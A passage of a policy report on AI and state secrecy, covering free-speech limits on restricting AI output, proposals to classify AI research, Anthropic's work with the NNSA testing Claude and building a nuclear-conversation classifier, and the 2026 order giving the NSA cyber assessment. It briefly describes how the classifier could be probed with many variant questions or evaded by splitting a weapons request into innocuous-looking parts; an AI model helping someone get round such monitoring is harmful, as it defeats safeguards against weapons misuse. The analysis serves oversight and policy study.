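Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the user's speech, but not as the model's own. Output without a human author may still have some protection through its readers' rights, because the Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.

A law requiring developers to block nuclear answers would restrict speech based on its content. Courts uphold such laws only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet this test, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A court order forbidding someone to publish a particular design would face the harder test from the Pentagon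 Papers case.

Mark and Scher think weights have much weaker free-speech protection than text, because weights instruct a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. The training algorithms that engineers write and discuss are probably protected. None of this is settled, but a district court has let a prosecution over the export of nuclear simulation software go ahead, rejecting the defence that "code is speech". If Mark and Scher are right, the government would have its easiest constitutional case against weights and its hardest against written designs, even though the definition of Restricted Data fits written designs best and weights worst.

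### Proposals to make AI research secret

Mark and Scher examine a similar secrecy scheme for research on AI itself, under which agencies could classify sensitive research even if it took place outside government, with penalties for publishing it. They use the Atomic Energy Act as the model, comparing computer chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, discusses the born-secret doctrine and would restrict some AI research. It justifies the restrictions by arguing that AI is difficult to control by monitoring chips alone. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests there are much more efficient methods still to find. More efficient chips would also make data centres easier to hide, because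 they would use less electricity for the same performance. Governments would have to keep updating the list of restricted research as the field changed.

The Atomic Energy Act gives no authority for any of this, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher also expect the courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. In *Progressive*, the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had done. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction, and that a court would want hard evidence.

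Defining the secret subject would be even harder. Atomic weapon design is a fairly narrow topic with few civilian uses, but a better way to train models could be equally useful to a hospital and to someone building a dangerous system, and its inventor might not know whether it counted as secret. The AEC had this problem with reactors and had to declassify whole subjects so that people could work. An agency in charge of AI research would have to do the same, much faster. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the delays of ordinary rule-making, which they say involves up to 90 days of White House review, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review.

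They also acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult. Someone who learns a nuclear secret still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to use it, while someone who learns an AI secret may need only computers. Jack Teixeira, who was arrested in 2023 for posting Top Secret documents in an online chat group, had lawful access to secrets and a duty to protect them. Most AI researchers have never accepted such a duty, and many live outside the United States.

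Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach, even for nuclear weapons, if ordinary people can get the secrets from a model. They suggest focusing on later steps towards a weapon. For a bomb, those include getting the nuclear material, which no model can supply. The nearest equivalent for AI is access to large numbers of chips, though developers would need fewer chips with more efficient algorithms.

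## How the NNSA tests AI models and what it can tell their developers

A developer that wants to know whether its model can help with a nuclear weapon has to ask the government, which in the United States usually means the NNSA and its laboratories. Their experts can test the model, but they can't freely explain the results to engineers without clearances. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked with the NNSA on this problem since 2024. Their partnership is the best documented of its kind, though nearly all the documentation comes from Anthropic.

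### Testing Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Accounts of when the partnership began differ by two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. But according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the company said in November 2024 that the NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April. Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024, so perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and testing started in April. On either date, the work began before the White House formally made the Energy Department (DOE) responsible for testing AI models for nuclear risks in October 2024.

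Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to make Claude available in a Top Secret computing environment. It believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one. NNSA staff then red-teamed the model there, trying to get it to help with nuclear weapons. The pilot started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran until February 2025.

A nuclear weapons expert who tests a chatbot on its public website sends every question to the company's computers, and the questions can reveal secrets. When the model runs in a Top Secret cloud, the expert can ask about a real design feature, compare the answer with classified data and keep a record of both. Anthropic receives none of this unless the NNSA decides to send it.

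The arrangement weakens the test in some ways. Top Secret networks are cut off from the public internet, so the testers may not have been able to combine the model with web searches, as ordinary users can. The results also depend on which version of the model the testers received. For its own biology tests, Anthropic often uses a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes Claude refuse dangerous requests. A tester with only the ordinary version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the information or is refusing to give it. Anthropic has not said which version the NNSA tests.

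It also did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Axios thought it unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration in January 2025, but this one did and had produced a tool by that summer.

### What each side could hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. The company said that reconciling the needs of a national security agency and a private business was harder than the engineering. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

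| What crossed | Direction | What the sender held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, run in a secure cloud | Anthropic to NNSA | Real users' conversations |
| High-level metrics and guidance | NNSA to Anthropic | Detailed results that could reveal nuclear secrets |
| A list of nuclear risk indicators, and example prompts | NNSA to Anthropic | Anything too highly classified for Anthropic's team |
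| Synthetic test prompts, with the classifier's labels | Anthropic to NNSA | Real users' prompts |
| Confirmation of the labels, and feedback | NNSA to Anthropic | Not stated |

The list of risk indicators was the most useful thing the NNSA sent Anthropic. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff listed signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and they wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's team. Marina Favaro, who leads the company's national security policy, told Wired in October 2025 that the list was controlled but not classified, so that technical staff and other companies could use it.

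High-level metrics are much less helpful to an engineer. If the NNSA reports only that a new model did worse on safety than the last one, the company can delay the release or add general precautions, but it can't find the faulty answers. With the indicators, Anthropic could act without knowing which answers were faulty, by watching for people who seemed to be looking for weapons information, whether or not Claude's replies to them were right.

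Anthropic could have hired people with the clearance DOE requires for Restricted Data, and the NNSA could have told those employees more. But they couldn't have put what they learned into an ordinary company system. A classifier trained on secret examples might itself contain secrets, for the same reason that a model's weights might, and Anthropic needed to run this classifier on commercial computers.

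Even an unclassified list of the topics that worry the NNSA could help a weapons programme, in the same way as the bibliography that DOE withheld from the Nth Country summary. The classifier could also help if someone sent it thousands of slightly different questions and saw which ones it flagged. Anthropic has described the classifier as a monitoring tool, which makes such probing harder because a user who gets an ordinary reply doesn't learn that the conversation has been flagged. The user may guess that it was flagged if Anthropic closes the account.

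### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the indicators to build a classifier that could label conversations in real time. Testing it on real conversations would have exposed users' data to a government agency, and using the NNSA's own test questions might have exposed secrets to Anthropic. So the teams took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign.

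They went through roughly the following cycle:

1. Anthropic generated prompts with a known label, harmful or benign.
2. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
3. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
4. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and started again.

The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In Anthropic's published results, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

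The method lets an agency that keeps secrets check a company's work, because the NNSA only has to say whether a label is right, not explain why. Corrections can still reveal information. If an expert changes a question's label from "benign" to "harmful", the company learns that the subject matters more than it had thought. The NNSA's staff presumably had to consider this each time they corrected a label, as they do when someone asks them to comment on a published weapon design.

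The test is fairly narrow. The NNSA provided the examples used to write the prompts and the indicators used to build the classifier, and it also checked the answers. A high score therefore shows that the classifier has learned the NNSA's distinctions, but not that the NNSA's list of indicators covers every route a clever user might take. Anthropic also hasn't said whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones the team had already used to improve the classifier. If the prompts were reused, the figures probably overstate the classifier's performance slightly.

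### What the percentages imply

Anthropic did not publish the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but the calculation below estimates them from its three percentages.

Let h be the share of the prompts that were harmful. The classifier was right about 94.8% of those and about all the rest, so:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

This gives h = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Anthropic rounded its percentages, so the true share could be from about 71% to 75%.

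In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were benign. The classifier wrongly labelled around a dozen of the harmful ones as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* puts this error at 5.2% of harmful conversations.

The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but by the usual statistical convention, that result is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of all benign conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 80 in a row right (0.963 to the power of 80 is roughly 0.05). Even that range assumes the benign prompts resembled what real users write.

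The difference matters in practice because hardly anyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects is building a bomb. In an invented example, 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, though the real proportion may be much smaller. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 innocent conversations, so only one flag in 390 would be a real attempt. At 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, and roughly one flag in 12 would be real. A small team could investigate the flags at the lower rate but would struggle at the higher one. A test on 80 benign prompts is too small to distinguish between the two rates.

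Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The sample was too small to support such a strong claim. A few thousand varied benign prompts would have supported it much better, and they would have been easy to produce because a benign prompt about reactors or radiotherapy contains no secrets.

### False flags during news from the Middle East

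The classifier did produce false positives when Anthropic added it to its safeguards as an experiment, monitoring a percentage of real Claude conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic didn't name the events, but it was writing two months after the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

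This kind of error is particularly awkward because it comes in bursts. Thousands of people read the same story about enrichment or centrifuges and ask similar questions on the same day. If the classifier wrongly flags one question, it is likely to wrongly flag many of the others. The team then has the most false flags to review during an international crisis, when a genuine attempt might also be most worrying.

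Anthropic runs flagged conversations through *hierarchical summarisation*, in which software summarises several conversations and assesses them together, so its reviewers didn't have to read all of these one by one. With the extra context, the system correctly identified the discussions as harmless. The first classifier can therefore be somewhat over-sensitive, provided the second step is good at removing its mistakes. Anthropic published no figures for the two steps combined, though these would have been more informative than figures for the classifier alone.

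Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know about the classifier. This is reassuring because they weren't trying to fit its categories. But Anthropic didn't say how many such prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any, and someone who writes a deliberately alarming prompt is easier to catch than someone trying to look like a student.

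The classifier's misses are harder to study than its false alarms. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can decide that the flag was wrong, but nobody reads most of the conversations the classifier passes. To estimate how many it misses, Anthropic would have to take a random sample of unflagged nuclear conversations and have experts read them. The experts best qualified to read them work for the NNSA, which can't see users' data.

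### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, told Wired that the exercise rested on weak evidence. If Anthropic hadn't trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, she argued, then passing the NNSA's tests showed only that the model lacked the relevant data, not that the NNSA's questions were thorough. She said a classifier built from that inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be "quite insufficient". She was also uneasy about largely unregulated companies getting access to very sensitive government information.

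Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, involves building systems to deal with risks before they arise. It said its work with the NNSA allowed it to assess the risk and create safeguards against misuse.

Khlaaf is right that a model can pass a test for reasons that won't last. A later model may reason well enough to work out information that an earlier one had never read, as the three Nth Country physicists did from public sources. That is a good reason to repeat the tests on every major model, but only a weak reason to think they were pointless. Outsiders also don't know whether Claude passed, because neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the results.

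Her objection to the classifier is harder to answer. The NNSA could give Anthropic only indicators that were safe to share, so the classifier may be weakest on the most secret subjects. Anthropic's reply explains why a company might build the tool early, but it doesn't address this weakness. The best defence is probably that spotting a person's purpose takes less secret knowledge than checking a design. Someone who wants a bomb will usually have to ask about things whose connection to bombs can be found in any textbook. But a skilled physicist could split the work into dull-looking questions that avoid the subject almost entirely, and no list that the NNSA can share is likely to stop that person.

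The partnership seems to have been designed to keep secrets from Anthropic, which received metrics, guidance, examples and a list. That the company received too little information to know how dangerous its own product was may be a better complaint than that it gained access to secrets.

### What developers publish about nuclear tests

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 has more than ten pages on the company's biological tests and one paragraph on nuclear ones. The company runs no nuclear evaluations and relies on the NNSA for them. It says that it does not publish the results and that the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic".

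This affects a decision that Anthropic makes in public. In the same card, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, nuclear weapons most clearly need a state. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. On the nuclear part, they presumably had little more than the NNSA's summary, which readers of the card don't have.

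Later cards omit the nuclear paragraph. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on chemical, biological and cyber risks but no nuclear section. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. By then the company had replaced its CBRN thresholds with CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. The June card also listed the subjects on which new classifiers would block Fable 5 from answering or pass the request to a less capable model. The list included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI, but not nuclear weapons.

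The missing section was the only regular public sign that the NNSA was testing each new Claude model, but its absence doesn't show that the testing has stopped. Anthropic never published the results, and the section could be missing because of the new thresholds. The classifier may also still be running.

Other developers have had to test their models without Restricted Data, which can't be used in tests on a company's ordinary computers, however expert the people who write the questions. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI wrote that it had used no US "classified information or restricted data" in its nuclear evaluations, that this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon, and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with DOE. It tested the model on unclassified questions about subjects such as enrichment and proliferation. Google's 2024 report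 on Gemini 1.5 describes experts putting open-ended adversarial questions to the model on radiological and nuclear subjects and rating its answers.

OpenAI's statement is unusually useful because it lets readers see what the test missed. A company that tests only with public information learns whether its model knows the public literature, and perhaps whether it can reason about it, but not whether an answer that goes beyond the literature is right. The NNSA can find that out but can't tell the public, so readers see results only from the weaker test.

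As a compromise, the NNSA could publish a short statement for each model it tests, giving the version, the dates, whether the testers had a helpful-only copy, and whether they recommended any changes before release. None of those facts would reveal how a weapon works, although a recommendation to change a model would suggest that the model contained information worth extracting. The NNSA could reduce this problem by stating instead that the developer had dealt with any recommendations.

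### Whether other developers use the classifier

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later. Anthropic hoped other companies would build similar safeguards with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that these companies could easily implement the tool. Favaro told Wired that ideally it would become a voluntary industry standard.

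No other developer seems to have announced that it uses the classifier. Some may have adopted it or built their own without saying so, since companies rarely disclose exactly what they monitor. Still, it is a little discouraging that none has announced using it after more than a year, given that Anthropic offered it as a blueprint.

The tool should transfer fairly well technically, because it reads conversations and doesn't depend on how a particular model works inside. A company would have to adjust it to its own users, who might include more engineers or more schoolchildren than Claude's, and find staff to handle the flags. Google or OpenAI could easily do both, but a start-up might find it hard to justify the staff for a risk it has never seen.

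The tool does almost nothing for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. For these models, the NNSA would have to advise the developer before release, and the developer would have to respond by changing the model or withholding it. High-level metrics might be enough for a decision to withhold the model, but with only those metrics the developer would have little idea how to change it effectively.

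### The 2026 dispute

The partnership ran into trouble in 2026 over a Pentagon contract unrelated to nuclear-risk testing. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic the contract, worth up to $200 million, the previous July. In new negotiations, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement. The Washington Post reported that the two sides argued about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile.

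On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase it out. When Salem (2026) asked the NNSA what this meant for its work with the company, a spokesperson said DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The Defense Department separately designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) dates the designation to 4 March, and Fortune (2026) reports that the department announced it the next day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the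 formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence.

The scope mattered to nuclear testing because private contractors run the NNSA's laboratories. For example, a subsidiary of Honeywell, a large defence contractor, manages Sandia National Laboratories. Such a company might have had to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic under Hegseth's reading, while under Amodei's a laboratory could still have tested Claude for the NNSA if the president's order allowed it.

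It was unclear whether the order allowed testing. An agency that tests a model for dangerous abilities isn't using it in the sense of relying on it to do the agency's work. But the agency does have to run the model on government computers, and it needs the company's cooperation to get new versions. An official who has just read a presidential order to stop immediately is unlikely to cite that distinction and keep testing. The government could easily have made an exception for safety testing, because an agency can test a product without buying it. CAISI, for instance, has assessed a Chinese model that no federal agency was planning to buy.

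Anthropic went to court, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order. The ruling allowed DOE to continue the partnership but didn't require it to. DOE doesn't appear to have announced the outcome of its review. Neither Anthropic nor DOE appears to have said publicly that the NNSA has tested a Claude model released since then, or that it has stopped testing them.

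Anthropic had begun to describe part of the work as finished even before the dispute. In December 2025, it announced a research partnership with DOE under the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. "Past" probably referred to building the classifier, since Anthropic still described the evaluations in the present tense two months later.

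Anthropic already has the indicators, so it can keep running the classifier without the government's permission, whatever DOE decides. But it can't find out alone whether the list of indicators is out of date. A more capable model may make a subject dangerous that the NNSA thought harmless in 2025, and only people who test the new model against nuclear secrets would notice.

CAISI has no nuclear team, so it couldn't have replaced the NNSA if DOE had stopped. When one agency holds all the expertise on a hazard, an unrelated dispute between the government and a company can leave the company with nobody to ask about that hazard.

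## How cyber capability assessment moved to the NSA

Nobody seriously disputed that the NNSA should judge nuclear findings, because no other agency could. For cyber capabilities, CAISI and the NSA were both candidates in the spring of 2026. CAISI had a cyber team and agreements with leading developers, and it published some of its results. The NSA had spent decades breaking into foreign systems, and the 2024 memorandum required it to develop classified tests of AI models. After weeks of argument inside the administration, the White House gave the NSA the deciding role in June.

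### The spring dispute

In April Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model found more than 10,000 flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials and helped push the White House to back some safety measures.

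The Commerce Department made the first public move on 5 May, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were told to take it down but not why.

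By then national security aides wanted intelligence agencies to do more of this work. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quoted one person who called the aides' dispute with Commerce a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Its supporters argued that if a model can find and exploit flaws by itself, intelligence agencies should examine it before release. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spies, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon. A third group, made up of aides close to the industry, wanted little testing by anyone.

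President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, required some reporting by developers, and provided for a 90-day review period. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition to the draft, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

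The order Trump signed on 2 June included a 30-day review. It gave CAISI no mandate and didn't mention it by name, and it didn't create the proposed intelligence centre.

### The order, clause by clause

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the verdict on a particular model, and commentators generally take it to cover both. Commerce, acting through NIST, has a say in designing the tests, but the director doesn't have to consult it about the result.

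The order doesn't name the official who decides when it is "appropriate" to share an assessment with the developer. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that thinks the NSA has mismeasured its model can't sue under the order. Christopher Koopman, who runs the pro-technology Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. The label has no direct legal consequences, which somewhat weakens his complaint. But a company that declines to hand over its model will be refusing a government that has already called the model dangerous.

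Under the voluntary process in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can let the government use it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The period ends when those partners get access, although many accounts say it ends at public release. For example, if a developer wants to give its model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the partners then use the model for a month to repair their systems, the public gets it in November.

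Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases. That is plausible if a developer would have spent the month on its own final tests anyway. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that 30 days might be too short to identify the risks.

Under the same section, developers and the government together choose the trusted partners to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But the order gives no criteria for choosing them and doesn't specify whether a foreign company or government could qualify.

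Section 2(d) provides for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. One covered model could supply it with thousands of flaws. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Ritika Verma thought it could become an early-warning system if it had strong access controls, while Nicholas Leiserson was alarmed that a department with no core competence in AI or cybersecurity was leading it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget.

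GOLD EAGLE also relies on the liability protections in the 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information. That law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The Senate voted in August to extend it only until 11 December, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of the whole arrangement.

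Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls against Anthropic, the first time anyone had used that authority to control access to an AI model. Protect Democracy describes a directive that gave the company ninety minutes to comply and led it to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited set of trusted partners, and BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June.

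The government could in practice use export controls to take a model off the market without any licensing system. Those controls belong to Commerce, and the order only lets the NSA label models. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary programme would be unwise to ignore the episode. It also makes Commerce's earlier prediction hard to test. Companies don't seem to have become less cooperative since the NSA took over, but that may be because they had just seen how quickly relations with the government could go wrong.

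### A threshold for hacking alone

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help a novice, step by step, make a dangerous biological virus. Under the order, its developer would have no particular reason to offer it for review, and the NSA's director would have no power to label it.

Cyber and general ability often rise together, so the tests will probably flag many models that are dangerous in other ways, but only because of their cyber ability. The government would get 30 days with such a model, but the order doesn't assign anyone to examine its knowledge of pathogens during that time. Jennifer Tang, in the Institute for Security and Technology's collection, thought the order left open how the United States would govern risks beyond cybersecurity. She also doubted that a benchmark could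 capture behaviour that appears only when a model works with outside tools and systems.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried it out. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that implementing the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which didn't explain the pause.

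Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported the order's aims, but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and to publish as much of CAISI's work as possible. His best example was CAISI's research on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses decide whether to use them.

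That example is awkward for the administration because a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model can't use a classified assessment, however good it is. The pause also applied to evaluations in general, including on subjects where the order gives the NSA no role.

Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered in public, and the administration doesn't appear to have announced an end to the pause. In July NIST announced a separate service, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models' performance in select areas with exclusive data. Measuring performance is useful, but it is different from finding out whether a model is dangerous.

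### The August framework

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. A White House official said it was ready on time and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies in staff-level meetings. The officials didn't plan to publish it, so people who weren't invited had to rely on leaks to learn what it said.

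Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings who talked to reporters. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". That wording is potentially broader than the order's, because a biological risk is also a national security risk. It might let officials review a model for biological risks, but it might equally just be imprecise, and the test might still measure only hacking.

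During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a nearly finished model lets officials see what users will get, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. The model's refusals may also keep reviewers from seeing what it can do. CAISI had dealt with this by getting versions with fewer safeguards, but it isn't clear whether the new reviewers will do the same.

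The framework excludes open-weight models, and reportedly nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exclusion is consistent with what Cairncross told a security conference on the day companies learned of it. He said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Smaller companies complained that they couldn't prepare for rules they hadn't seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company without a briefing would struggle to decide whether to opt in. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics also worried the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start. A software firm with early access to a model that finds flaws can repair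 its products weeks before a competitor knows there is something to look for.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all AI models. DiMolfetta noted that such access can mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which he meant, name any company, or confirm that a developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. Access to all models would go well beyond the framework, which applies only to closed models above a threshold.

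### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group concerned with the abuse of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. On 1 September it sued ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury, but not the NSA. The group didn't ask for the benchmark or the thresholds, and it argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the order makes only the benchmarking secret.

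The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld every record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported this. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviewed the government's list, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

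| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

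National security is a surprising reason to withhold the framework itself, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. In August, a White House official had told reporters that the framework was unclassified, and that this didn't oblige anyone to "broadcast" it. Perhaps officials classified it afterwards. Perhaps only a few passages refer to the secret benchmark, but then one would expect the government to release the rest, and the government wrote that no part could reasonably be separated. Officials had also gone through the document with companies' staff, and everyone present should have had a clearance if it was classified at the time.

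The listed messages about trusted partners concern early access to "a covered model", which is good evidence that the system was working by mid-September, although Kosiba did not say so. The first message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. It may well have been about OpenAI's announcement the next day that it was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies sent to ONCD. Trusted partners therefore seem to be mostly a developer's existing customers, approved by the government.

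The order directs developers to "engage the Federal Government" without naming an office. The NSA's director judges the model, but a company that wants to release it to partners seems to deal largely with ONCD, a policy office in the White House. CAISI is still officially industry's primary point of contact. A large company with staff in Washington can manage all three relationships, but a small one that discovers something alarming may not know which office to call.

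No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions yet. The group can still challenge them, and a judge could inspect the records privately before deciding.

### Whether the NSA is the right assessor

The NSA's main advantage is its knowledge of what real attackers can do. A civilian tester can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but the NSA can also compare the model's method with those foreign intelligence services already use, and so judge whether it would help a hostile state or only an amateur. The NSA can build tests from flaws that aren't public, which no model can have memorised from the internet. It also has buildings and networks designed to protect secrets, which a collection of unreleased models would need because it would attract spies. The Congressional Research Service raised this risk about putting sensitive model details in federal systems.

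There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret too. Hickok (2026), one of the order's sharper critics, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the threshold were published, developers would also know exactly how far they could go without triggering a review.

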